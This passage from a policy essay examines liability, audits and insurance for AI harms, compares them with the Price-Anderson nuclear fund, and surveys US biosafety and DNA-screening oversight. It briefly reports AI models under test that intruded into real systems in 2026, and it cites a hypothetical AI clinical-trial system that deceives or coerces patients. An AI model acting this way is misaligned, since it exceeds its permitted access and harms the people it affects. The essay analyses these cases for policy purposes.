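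With these invented figures, the company should test once victims can win more than 30 percent of such cases without its records. Courts could encourage testing by treating a failure to test as strong evidence of negligence and by requiring less proof of causation. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts already treat a failure to follow industry safety practice as strong evidence of negligence, so a developer that skips a test most competitors run is taking a legal risk.

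Strict liability would make the company's knowledge matter less, but victims would still need evidence that the model caused the harm. That evidence would become more damaging to the company, because the company could no longer defend itself by showing that it had been careful.

Ramakrishnan cites the legal scholars Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira, who argue that negligence suits also uncover evidence about companies' conduct because plaintiffs have to prove fault. The *Raine* family's allegations about rushed testing are an example. But a lawsuit can't uncover the result of a test that nobody ran, and it usually begins after someone is hurt.

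Developers also sometimes investigate despite the legal risk. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for more intrusions and published the full transcript of the most worrying one, which plaintiffs can read. Reputation, regulators or a sincere concern for safety can evidently outweigh the fear of lawsuits. Still, LASST sued OpenAI ten weeks after the company disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, which may make other developers more reluctant to disclose intrusions.

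Ramakrishnan proposes that developers pay extra damages if they fail to investigate or disclose harm, or if they don't employ independent auditors. After a catastrophe, directors could be personally liable if the company had no independent auditor. He thinks governments would still need to require investigation before anyone is hurt. This is the most convincing part of his argument, because developers couldn't choose to stay ignorant if testing were mandatory.

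### Audits as evidence or as a shield

A developer can present a favorable audit as evidence that it took reasonable care. The audit wouldn't settle the case, because courts usually treat compliance with regulations as necessary but not sufficient. Its value would depend on what the auditor examined. A report that Anthropic followed its testing policy would be weak evidence of reasonable care in the intrusion cases if nobody had checked whether the test machines could reach the internet.

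An audit can also help the victim. If the developer released the model without a fix the auditor had recommended, the report would show that the developer knew of the danger. Companies may therefore ask auditors for narrow or vaguely worded reports. A legal duty to commission audits with a minimum scope would make that harder. Victims may also need auditors as expert witnesses, but Ramakrishnan expects that testers who rely on developers for access may be unwilling to testify.

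California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have given audits a much stronger effect. A private body approved by the state could certify an AI model, and the developer could use the certificate as a defense in lawsuits over injury or property damage. This defense would reward developers for letting outsiders look for problems, which partly answers Ramakrishnan's concern. A small company would also know in advance what it had to do to avoid a ruinous lawsuit.

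However, victims would bear the losses from an auditor's mistakes. Women with defective PIP implants could at least sue the firm that had certified the implants. If a state gave developers a shield like the one in SB 813 and Congress gave auditors the immunity in the July FRONTIER Act, the victims of a badly certified model might have nobody to sue. Developers would also value a lenient certificate more, which would increase the pressure on auditors who depend on their fees.

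A legislature could instead have courts presume that a certified developer was careful, but let victims disprove it with evidence that the audit missed something important or that the developer misled the auditor. The extra damages that Ramakrishnan describes for developers without an independent auditor would be safer still, because they would give companies a financial reason to hire one without taking away anyone's right to sue.

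## Insolvency, insurance and the nuclear accident fund

A court can order an AI developer to pay for a catastrophe, but victims can collect only what the developer has and what its insurance covers. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages a court could award. Victims of such a defendant aren't fully compensated, and liability gives the defendant less reason to prevent a loss that it could never pay for.

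### Why a company that can't pay takes too little care

Suppose a precaution costs $100 million and removes a 1 percent chance of a $50 billion loss. The expected harm is $500 million, five times the cost of the precaution. But a developer with only $5 billion to lose expects to pay 1 percent of that, or $50 million, so it declines the precaution. Only a company with at least $10 billion to lose would find the precaution worth buying.

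Developers have even less financial reason to take a precaution that makes a catastrophe smaller. If it cut the possible loss from $50 billion to $10 billion, expected harm would fall by $400 million, but the developer would go bankrupt either way and save nothing. Weil makes this point in his essay for the magazine Noema. Strict liability doesn't help much, since it makes a company more likely to owe damages without giving it more money to pay them.

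The problem is worse for a start-up than for a company like Google, which could pay for much larger losses. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) adds that the most successful developers may be those that most underestimate the risks. Suing the person who misused the model is rarely an alternative. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) notes that a terrorist group is unlikely to have enough money within a court's reach to pay for the damage from an attack.

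### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil proposes making developers pay for uninsurable risks before a catastrophe happens. Courts would add punitive damages, a sum on top of the victim's compensation, in smaller cases where the harm is related to a risk too large for anyone to pay for.

His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces some, and they fall ill and sue. The system has turned out to be misaligned in a way that a court can deal with, but its developer couldn't have known in advance that the damage would be so limited. Weil would therefore charge the developer for the larger risk it took. He gives the formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

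S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

S is the punitive award to one victim. N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate, given what the developer knew or should have known when it trained or released the system. CP is the victim's ordinary damages, and CT is the total of ordinary damages for all such victims. EP measures how much the precautions that would have prevented this victim's injury would also have reduced the catastrophic risk, and EA is the average of that measure across all the injuries.

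Suppose the trial system carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, so that N is $100 million. If the patients' injuries total $2 million and one patient's injuries account for $200,000 of that, that patient gets a tenth of N, or $10 million, when EP equals EA. If EP were half of EA, the award would be $5 million. The last term, EP/EA, is meant to stop developers from suppressing the small, visible harms without reducing the large risk.

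The intrusions of 2026 show how hard EP would be to estimate. Better isolation of the test machines would have prevented the break-ins without making the models less reckless, which suggests a low EP. Training the models to stop when they encountered real systems would have reduced both risks, which suggests a high EP. A jury would have to decide which precaution was relevant.

American law is also an obstacle. Courts allow punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil found no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. He thinks legislation is more likely than judges to change this, but a statute would still have to comply with the Constitution. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court wrote that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would satisfy due process. The patient's $10 million is 50 times the compensation.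 Colby (2008), writing in the Yale Law Journal, discusses a later ruling that a state can't use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people outside the case, a group that includes nearly everyone Weil's damages are meant to protect.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) adds practical objections. Small harms that reliably indicate a catastrophic risk may be hard to find, and courts would estimate the connection inconsistently. A developer facing unpredictable damages awards might decide that good lawyers were a better investment than safety research.

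The awards could also become too large to collect. Weil mentions a system with a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction. If each of 8 billion lives is worth $10 million, the expected harm, N, is $80 billion, and most start-ups would again be judgment-proof. Weil concedes that his approach works poorly if developers expect few near misses. He would also require developers to carry more insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities increase. He was still advocating this combination in early 2026, according to a talk notice from Harvard College (2026).

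### How the Price-Anderson Act works

Nuclear power raised the same problem in the 1950s, when utilities and reactor suppliers wanted protection from claims that could ruin them. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes how the act arranges payment for one accident at a large commercial reactor:

| Layer | Who pays | Maximum |
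|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | Insurers of the plant where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Industry pool | Owners of all 95 covered reactors, at $158.0 million per reactor | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, at 5 percent of their pool contribution | About $750 million |
| Losses above the cap | Congress decides | No set amount |

The first three layers total about $16.3 billion, and the law caps the industry's liability for the accident at that amount. The pool holds no money in advance. Reactor owners are committed to paying into it if an accident uses up the private insurance. They pay at most $24.7 million per reactor each year, so full payment could take about seven years.

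The act also channels claims to the reactor's owner. If a faulty valve causes a release of radiation, victims don't have to find out who made the valve, because the owner must pay any damages courts award to the public. After a severe release, the owner must give up most of its legal defenses. Ordinary American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, so a homeowner near the plant depends on this system.

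Insurance for the first layer is fairly cheap. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average 2025 premium for a single-reactor site at about $1.1 million. One group of insurers, American Nuclear Insurers, sells all of this coverage.

The largest test so far was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurers advanced living expenses to families who evacuated, reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages, and later settled a class action for economic losses. Claims and legal costs came to about $71 million, roughly half of the $140 million in private insurance then available. The last lawsuit ended in 2003. No American accident has yet required money from the industry pool.

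### Whether the cap is a subsidy

Critics of the act say the cap spares the nuclear industry the full cost of a major accident and so gives it an unfair advantage over other energy sources. Supporters answer that victims get a reliable source of money, probably sooner than through ordinary lawsuits, and that taxpayers have paid little.

Both sides can be right, because they compare the act with different alternatives. Without the act, a utility might go bankrupt after paying a few billion dollars, so victims could easily receive less compensation. But if the law required owners to insure the whole loss, they would have to pay for coverage above the cap, which they now get for free. The industry still considers the liability limits essential for building new reactors in the United States, so they are evidently worth a lot to it.

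The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan shows how far the damage from a nuclear accident could exceed the American cap on liability. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports of more than $90 billion in damage to the public. Liability for a similar American accident involving three reactors at one site would be capped at $47.8 billion. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that capping liability doesn't limit the harm.

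The act is also better at compensating victims than at deterring accidents. Owners pay the same amount into the pool for each covered reactor, so the owner at fault owes no more per reactor than any other owner. But sharing the bill gives owners a reason to police one another. Trout describes how they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice. When one utility ignored its warnings, the institute sent them to the company's board and the federal regulator, which led to two top executives being dismissed.

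### Trout's version for AI

Trout proposed a similar system for what he calls Critical AI Occurrences, events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A legislature might define them by the amount of damage, the type of failure, the involvement of weapons of mass destruction or the effect on critical infrastructure. Liability for these events would be:

- strict, so that victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness;
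- exclusive, so that only the developer of the frontier model would owe damages;
- limited by a cap, which Trout would set well above what developers could pay on their own.

Developers would have to carry insurance for this liability, so they would pay for the risk before any accident happened. In the earlier example, an insurer that covered the full $50 billion would have to charge at least $500 million for the 1 percent risk. The developer could avoid that charge by spending $100 million on the precaution, provided the insurer could confirm that the precaution worked.

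If the cap were only $8 billion, the insurer would charge about $80 million, and the developer would again skip the precaution. Trout argues that a cap far above, say, $200 billion would probably make developers less active rather than more careful. He defends exclusive liability as a way to reduce lawsuits and prevent one accident from triggering claims on many insurance policies. A drawback is that a hospital that ignored the developer's safety instructions would owe nothing.

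### Whether AI meets the conditions

Trout's system requires few operators, an accident the law can define, losses insurers can estimate, and insurers who inspect. AI meets the first condition best. If the 12 developers with models above the European compute threshold in mid-2025 had to match the nuclear pool's $15 billion, each would owe $1.25 billion after a catastrophe, which the largest could afford. However, the government might respond by suspending other companies' models too, and they would then owe the money just as they lost their revenue.

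An AI accident is much harder to define than a release of radiation. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over which events count as an "AI incident" for insurance. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report by the think tank CSIS paid for by Fathom, describes a cautionary case from computer security. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought over whether a policy exclusion for acts of war applied, in a dispute involving about $1.4 billion that they settled in January 2024. Trout's inclusion of events that "easily could have" caused a catastrophe would invite more such disputes, although insurers could also learn the most from near misses.

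Nuclear insurers also had little accident data when they began. They modeled how a reactor might fail rather than relying only on past claims, and Trout expects insurers to do the same for AI. But a reactor stays in one place and changes slowly. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the length of tasks AI agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months, so a risk model could become outdated before the policy expires. The paper also reports that three companies supply the models for more than 80 percent of deployments. A flaw in one popular model could cause losses for thousands of insured businesses at once, whereas a reactor accident mostly harms one region.

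Inspection is the condition where law could help most. Nuclear insurers send specialist engineers to plants and share their recommendations with the owners. An insurer has more reason than a hired auditor to inspect carefully, because it has to pay if it misses a problem that leads to an accident. But competition can weaken this incentive. CSIS describes research by the law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff, who concluded that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of coverage and did little to improve their customers' security. Trout expects AI insurers to avoid this because they would have to pool their money to cover such large risks, leaving little competition. Insurers would still need access to unreleased models and internal records, and a law could make that access a condition of the mandatory policy.

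### The AI insurance market in 2026

In 2026, many insurers were preparing to stop covering AI. Most existing business policies were written before generative AI became common and don't mention it, so they may cover AI losses that the insurer never priced. Insurers call this silent coverage. Standard wording to exclude generative AI from general liability policies became available in January, and CSIS reports that more than 60 insurance groups had filed to adopt AI exclusions. State regulators had approved more than 80 percent of such requests by April, according to CSIS, which cites reporting by The Information. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a business could lose its coverage because a plaintiff mentioned AI in a complaint.

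Approval doesn't mean an insurer will use an exclusion. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to. In July, the company that drafts the industry's standard policies confirmed it was working on exclusions for AI agents as well.

Some insurers have begun selling policies written specifically for AI. Munich Re's policy pays out when a model performs worse than an agreed standard. Armilla AI offers up to $25 million of coverage for problems such as inaccurate output and regulatory violations. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million, a thousandth of the $50 billion loss in the earlier example.

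Developers can buy somewhat more coverage. OpenAI had reportedly obtained up to $300 million by October 2025, but Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case. Developers also use contracts to limit what they owe business customers. OpenAI's standard terms cap its total liability at what the customer paid in the last 12 months, with an exception for intellectual property claims. These limits don't bind people injured by the model who aren't party to the contract.

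A few insurers now audit their customers or have others do it. AIUC requires customers to be certified against its own safety standard for AI agents, with outside evaluations every quarter. Underwriters at Beazley ask customers how they govern their use of AI, which is cheaper but depends on honest answers. These checks mostly concern businesses that sell or use AI products, and they don't show that an insurer could judge whether an unreleased frontier model might cause a catastrophe. Trout and colleagues still think coverage in the billions is achievable by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards. Trout now works for AIUC, and several coauthors work for insurers or brokers, so they have a commercial interest in this market.

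The exclusions may be temporary. CSIS cites the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who expect AI insurance to develop as cyber insurance did. Insurers excluded computer losses from ordinary policies and then built a separate market for them, although that took about 20 years.

### Whether strict liability costs its beneficiaries more

Even if insurers offer enough coverage, somebody has to pay for it. Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could leave the people it protects worse off. He is a law professor at New York University and leads the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI.

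Many victims already have health insurance, which pays their medical bills however the injury happened. Under broader liability, AI companies would buy insurance for many of the same injuries and raise prices to cover it, so customers would pay for overlapping coverage. Suppose strict liability prevented $10 million of injuries a year that negligence law would not, but added $15 million to total insurance costs. The people who use AI products would be safer, but $5 million worse off overall. Geistfeld claims only that most legal scholars leave the extra insurance costs out of the comparison, not that users must end up worse off.

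In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue favors liability without fault for physical harm from products such as self-driving cars and medical AI. Logue argues that customers have no financial reason to choose a safer AI product, because health insurers don't charge them more for using a risky one. If manufacturers had to cover all physical injuries, the price of risky products would rise.

Geistfeld's objection is strongest for ordinary injuries to customers, who pay for the extra insurance through prices and often have coverage already. It is weaker for a catastrophe, such as an AI cyberattack that cuts off a town's water supply. The town may never have bought anything from the developer, and health insurance wouldn't pay to replace its pumps.

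### A staged federal backstop

CSIS proposes that Congress prepare a layered system of coverage for AI catastrophes, like Price-Anderson's, but delay putting it into effect. The government would first collect data on AI incidents and identify which losses businesses can't insure. Congress would then define the kind of failure and the amount of loss that would trigger payment, and name an official to certify that those conditions had been met. CSIS cites a sketch by Trout and colleagues that combines about $500 million of private coverage, an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars, and federal money above that.

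The federal layer would go further than Price-Anderson does for large reactors, since Congress has promised only to consider paying losses above the nuclear cap. European countries commit public money more firmly. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* describes the Paris Convention on nuclear liability, which combines at least €700 million of private insurance with €500 million from the national government and €300 million jointly from the member states.

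The argument for waiting is strong, because a guarantee written now would rest on very little data. CSIS adds that the backstop would cost nothing if the private market develops well, because it would never pay out, but this leaves out its effect on behavior. In the example of the $50 billion loss, suppose ten developers shared a $20 billion pool equally. The developer creating the 1 percent risk would expect to pay about $5 million in premiums and $20 million toward the pool, half the $50 million it expected to pay with no scheme. It would therefore have even less reason to buy the $100 million precaution. The other nine would together expect to pay $180 million for its risk and should want to stop it, but it would be reluctant to let competitors inspect its models.

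A fee for the federal guarantee could restore the incentive if it depended on each developer's own risk. The government's share of the loss would be $29.5 billion, so a fair fee for a 1 percent risk would be $295 million, nearly three times the cost of the precaution. Trout notes that the fees nuclear operators paid for federal protection depended only on a plant's power output, so owners couldn't lower them by running the plant more safely. For AI, he proposes that the government set fees by surveying experts, including the developers, and reward answers that were more common than the group had predicted. In theory this encourages honesty, but Trout acknowledges that it needs more testing. The estimates would also have to be fairly accurate. If the experts put that 1 percent risk at 0.1 percent, the fee would fall to $29.5 million, and the developer would again save money by skipping the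 precaution.

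## How biosafety and biosecurity oversight works

The United States has rules about who may work with dangerous pathogens and how, which are meant to prevent laboratory accidents and thefts. Most of these rules bind only institutions that accept federal research money. The main exception is a program for about 60 listed pathogens and toxins, which applies to everyone who handles them. Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens have no accident fund like the nuclear industry's.

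### Biosafety levels

Scientists match their precautions to the danger of an experiment by choosing one of four biosafety levels. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) describe the levels in a joint manual, and each level adds to the precautions of the one below. Some AI companies have borrowed the idea to grade their models.

| Level | Typical agents | Main requirements |
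|---|---|---|
| 1 | Microbes that don't normally make healthy adults ill | Hand-washing, protective clothing, no food or drink; work on an open bench |
| 2 | Agents of moderate danger, such as *Salmonella* | Restricted access and specific training; a ventilated cabinet for work that could cause splashes or airborne droplets |
| 3 | Agents that can cause serious or fatal disease when inhaled, such as tuberculosis | All open work in cabinets; two sets of self-closing doors; air that flows inward and doesn't recirculate |
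| 4 | Often fatal agents with no reliable vaccine or treatment, such as Marburg virus | An isolated zone with filtered exhaust; full-body suits with their own air supply, or sealed cabinets; a shower on the way out |

The right biosafety level depends on the work as well as the microbe. A laboratory can test a patient's blood for HIV at level 2 but should move to level 3 to grow large amounts of concentrated virus.

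The manual is advisory unless another rule requires laboratories to follow it. A laboratory doesn't need a federal license just because it works at biosafety level 3 or 4. The Government Accountability Office has complained since 2009 that no federal agency is responsible for tracking how many such laboratories the country has.

### Biosafety committees and the NIH Guidelines

NIH, the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, issued its first guidelines on genetic engineering in 1976. Under the current NIH Guidelines, an institution must have a biosafety committee of at least five people, including at least two with no other connection to the institution. The committee reviews planned experiments, sets the biosafety level and checks that the staff and facilities are suitable. The riskiest experiments also need approval from NIH.

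The Guidelines cover only engineered genetic material. A team that studies a natural strain of tuberculosis is outside them, but comes under them if it adds a gene. In August 2026 NIH published a draft replacement that would close this gap by covering natural human pathogens, toxins and prions too. NIH (2026) sets out the main changes in a comparison table:

- Institutions would give NIH a written assurance of compliance, which NIH would have to approve every four years.
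- A committee could let one member approve some kinds of low-risk work, which the current rules forbid.
- Institutions would have to post every incident report on a public website. At present, outsiders have to request the reports under the Freedom of Information Act.

Public reports could help other laboratories avoid the same accident, but some staff may hesitate to report small mistakes if their neighbors will read about them. The comment period ended on October 19, and the policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes the final version.

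NIH enforces these rules through the terms of its grants. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) explains that an institution receiving any NIH money would have to apply the new policy to all its biohazard research, whoever paid for it. A company with no NIH funding could ignore the policy unless some other rule applied. Cambridge, Massachusetts, for instance, has required private laboratories in the city to follow the NIH Guidelines since the early 1980s.

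### The Federal Select Agent Program

Congress created the present system for the most dangerous agents in 2002, after someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores and killed five people. The CDC and the Agriculture Department's inspection service run it. They keep a list of "select agents", which includes Ebola virus, the anthrax bacterium and several pathogens of livestock and crops. They must review the list at least every two years. Possessing a select agent without registration is illegal unless an exemption applies.

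To register, an organization names the agents it wants to hold, the rooms where it will keep them and an official responsible for compliance. Before getting access, everyone must pass a security risk assessment, in which the FBI checks criminal, immigration and terrorism databases. The law bars fugitives, unlawful drug users and people convicted of serious crimes, among others. For "Tier 1" agents, which would do the most damage in an attack, employers must also assess whether staff are reliable, before and after granting them access. A laboratory needs federal approval before it sends a select agent to another laboratory.

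Inspectors visit before registration and at intervals afterward, and may arrive unannounced. The program can suspend or revoke a registration. Civil fines can reach $250,000 for a person and $500,000 for an organization, before adjustment for inflation. Unregistered possession can lead to up to five years in prison.

The latest annual report from the Federal Select Agent Program covers 2024:

| Measure | 2024 |
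|---|---|
| Registered organizations | 230 |
| Inspections | 196 |
| People with active security risk assessments | 8,902 |
| People denied access | 18 |
| Reported thefts | 0 |
| Reported losses | 9 |
| Reported releases | 273 |
| Registrations suspended or revoked | 0 |

Eight of the nine losses were record-keeping errors, and the laboratory found the missing material in the ninth case. "Release" is a broad term that includes a spill outside a cabinet or a needle-stick injury. None of the 273 releases caused illness or spread beyond a laboratory. The program also issued 164 final inspection reports in 2025, according to a summary it published in June (Federal Select Agent Program, 2026).

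These reassuring figures rely on laboratories to report their own losses and releases, so they leave out any that staff missed or hid. Inspectors also can't visit a laboratory they don't know about. Since 2003 the authorities have learned of at least 100 discoveries of select agents at unregistered sites, according to *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting*, a summary of a CDC notice. In 2014, government scientists clearing out a storage room near Washington found vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s.

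### Live anthrax from Dugway

The program's worst known inspection failure happened at a registered government laboratory. Dugway Proving Ground, an Army test site in Utah, grew anthrax spores and used gamma radiation to try to kill them so that other laboratories could safely use them to develop detectors. In May 2015, a private laboratory in Maryland grew live bacteria from one of these supposedly dead samples and alerted the CDC.

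The Government Accountability Office later put the total at 575 shipments of live anthrax to 194 laboratories and contractors worldwide between 2004 and 2015. About 30 people took preventive antibiotics, most of them at an American air base in South Korea. Nobody fell ill, and a Defense Department review concluded that the small numbers of live spores had posed no risk to the general public.

Dugway tested its spores after irradiating them, but the tests were poor. The Defense Department rechecked 33 stored batches and found live spores in 17. Its review found that laboratories lacked good data on how much radiation was needed to kill the spores, and that they tested only a small part of each batch. If ten spores in a batch survive and the laboratory tests 5 percent of the material, the chance of missing all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. Spores damaged by radiation may also recover,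 so a batch could pass a test soon after treatment and still grow bacteria the following month.

Federal inspectors missed the error partly because the regulations exempted dead agents. Once Dugway had classed a batch as dead, it could send the spores by commercial courier to unregistered laboratories without needing approval. The regulations also set no standard for proving that an agent was dead. An inspector could therefore find locked rooms and accurate records of the live stock while live spores left the site labeled as dead. Federal regulators had already investigated Dugway in 2007 for shipping anthrax that it had failed to kill completely.

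An Army investigation found no single cause, but it criticized Dugway's leaders and recommended holding 12 people accountable. The Defense Department stopped shipping inactivated anthrax while it reviewed its methods, and put its laboratories under a single biosafety authority led by the Army. Since 2017, the select agent regulations have required laboratories to validate their method of killing an agent, test the result, issue a certificate with the material and report failures. Older records give little indication of how common such failures were. The select agent program knew of ten from 2003 to 2015, and the Government Accountability Office found 11 more.

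### Research that could make pathogens more dangerous

The select agent rules mainly control who may hold a pathogen, while separate policies cover what scientists may do to it. In gain-of-function research, scientists change a pathogen in ways that may make it more harmful, more contagious or able to infect new species. This research can help them design vaccines and anticipate how a virus will evolve, but an accident could release a pathogen more dangerous than any found in nature.

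The Biden administration published a policy on high-risk biological research in May 2024. It covered work with listed agents that might have certain dangerous results, and any work likely to create or strengthen a pathogen that could cause a pandemic. Institutions and funding agencies weighed the risks against the benefits, and an agency could fund a risky project if the project had adequate safeguards.

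President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on May 5, 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect. The order suspended federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function" research and called for a replacement policy within 120 days. According to a Chinese magazine article, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), agencies paused 40 projects that year, about half of them on tuberculosis.

The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out on July 20, more than ten months late. It bans federal funding for research that could have serious consequences for society and that aims at, or has a substantial risk of, any of seven outcomes. These include making an agent more transmissible, helping it resist treatment and recreating an extinct one. The policy also bans funding for work in "countries of concern".

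Research that might have one of these outcomes, but isn't clearly in the banned group, goes through a review:

1. The lead scientist states in writing whether the project might qualify, and the university or company certifies the statement.
2. If it might, the scientist and an institutional committee analyze the risks and benefits before applying for money.
3. If the agency wants to fund the project, they write a full assessment and a plan that changes the experiments to avoid the banned outcomes.
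4. A single independent review body advises the agency, normally within 90 days.
5. The committee checks the project at least once a year. If the work turns out to meet the definition of banned research, the scientist must stop at once and notify the agency within 24 hours.

The review body may also audit up to 25 percent of scientists' statements that their work raises no concern. Violators can lose their current grants and become ineligible for new ones for up to five years. The policy ties compliance to payment under the False Claims Act, so a false certification could lead to a fraud suit.

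The government has not yet replaced the pause with a settled system. The policy gave agencies until October 18 to set up the review body and until November 17 to publish guidance. Institutions have until January 16, 2027 to form their committees. Projects that agencies have already paused must wait for the guidance and the review body, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

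SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who want tighter rules fear that vague wording will make matters less clear. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter oversight, said the policy could prove either too lax or too strict. For example, a tuberculosis study might produce a drug-resistant strain, and resistance is one of the seven outcomes. But tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it, so whether the policy applies depends on how a reviewer reads "significant negative societal consequences".

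The American Society for Microbiology objects to the ban itself. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the country should invest in safer facilities and training rather than risk prohibiting research that helps detect and treat disease. Supporters of a ban can answer that good facilities still have accidents, and that even one accident with a contagious enough pathogen would be unacceptable.

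The older policy's lists were easier to apply, but a list can't include a virus that nobody has discovered yet. The new definition covers any biological agent, but it leaves researchers less certain about which experiments it covers. Agencies could reduce that uncertainty by publishing examples of experiments that do and don't meet the definition.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Scientists often order DNA from companies that build it to a specified sequence. A customer could in principle order parts of a dangerous pathogen this way without handling a registered sample. To screen an order, the supplier checks who the customer is and compares the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins.

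The federal government first recommended voluntary nucleic acid screening in 2010, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). An April 2024 framework required federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screened. A May 2025 executive order told officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed that deadline by 15 months.

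The White House issued the new policy on November 5, 2026. Recipients of federal life sciences money will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from approved suppliers, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's commentary *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

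Under the 2024 framework, suppliers largely vouched for themselves. Now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will write standards, test the screening services and try to get past them. A supplier must:

- send every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) through a service that NIST has verified;
- verify the customer's identity and legitimacy;
- report flagged orders to federal authorities;
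- keep records for at least eight years.

A new benchtop machine must not run any job that a verified service hasn't authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. The penalties are similar to those for banned pathogen research, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

Biosecurity experts mostly welcomed the policy but found several gaps, described in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). Kevin Esvelt of MIT pointed out that orders below the length limit escape screening. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the rule leaves out synthesizers already in use, and that people can alter DNA without ordering it. Drew Endy of Stanford doubted that NIST would get enough money for the work. Verification depends on good tests, so a lack of money at NIST could undo much of the improvement over self-certification.

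The policy doesn't cover private customers. A supplier that sells to both universities and private companies may screen everyone, but one with only private customers can save money by not screening. ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) had already argued that only Congress could fix this, because many commercial orders involve no federal funds. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar have introduced a bill that would require every provider selling to American customers to screen orders, with audits and adversarial tests, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. NTI reports that major American synthesis companies support legislation covering the whole market, which would stop less careful rivals from undercutting them.

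In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) examines screening efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. Hopkins suggests that American rules could spread through trade, since foreign suppliers would have to screen to keep American customers.

### What private laboratories may do

The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) finds no overarching federal law on biosafety and biosecurity with enforceable penalties beyond the Select Agent Program.

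| Rule | Legal force | Private laboratory without federal money |
|---|---|---|
| Select agent regulations | Law, with civil and criminal penalties | Must comply if it holds a listed agent |
| Biosafety level manual | Guidance | Optional, unless another rule requires it |
| NIH Guidelines | Condition of NIH funding | Exempt |
| July 2026 policy on dangerous research | Condition of federal life sciences funding | "Strongly encouraged" to have similar oversight |
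| November 2026 DNA screening policy | Condition of federal life sciences funding | Exempt |

A company could therefore try to make an unlisted virus more contagious without asking any of these bodies for permission. The July policy acknowledges that stopping all such research would require new legislation. In the meantime, the government warns that private institutions without similar oversight may find it harder to get federal money later, but this won't deter a company that doesn't want federal money.

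This gap has already caused problems in Reedley, California, where a city inspector noticed a garden hose running into a supposedly empty warehouse in December 2022. Inside was an unlicensed laboratory with about 1,000 mice and containers labeled with the names of pathogens, including HIV and malaria. The CDC found no sign of select agents, but it relied on the labels and didn't test the samples. Local officials had to handle much of the cleanup.

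Unlike the United States, Canada requires a license for work with most human pathogens, in both public and private laboratories. A comparable American law would add paperwork for many ordinary laboratories, but Congress could limit it to biosafety levels 3 and 4 or to the research that the July policy describes.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. Nearly 190 countries have joined, but the convention has no inspectors. A small office in Geneva collects yearly declarations about laboratories and outbreaks, but many governments don't submit them. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation.

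The original negotiators left out inspections because the Soviet Union opposed them and because Western governments doubted that inspectors could find a hidden program. The Soviet Union then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government didn't admit the truth until 1992.

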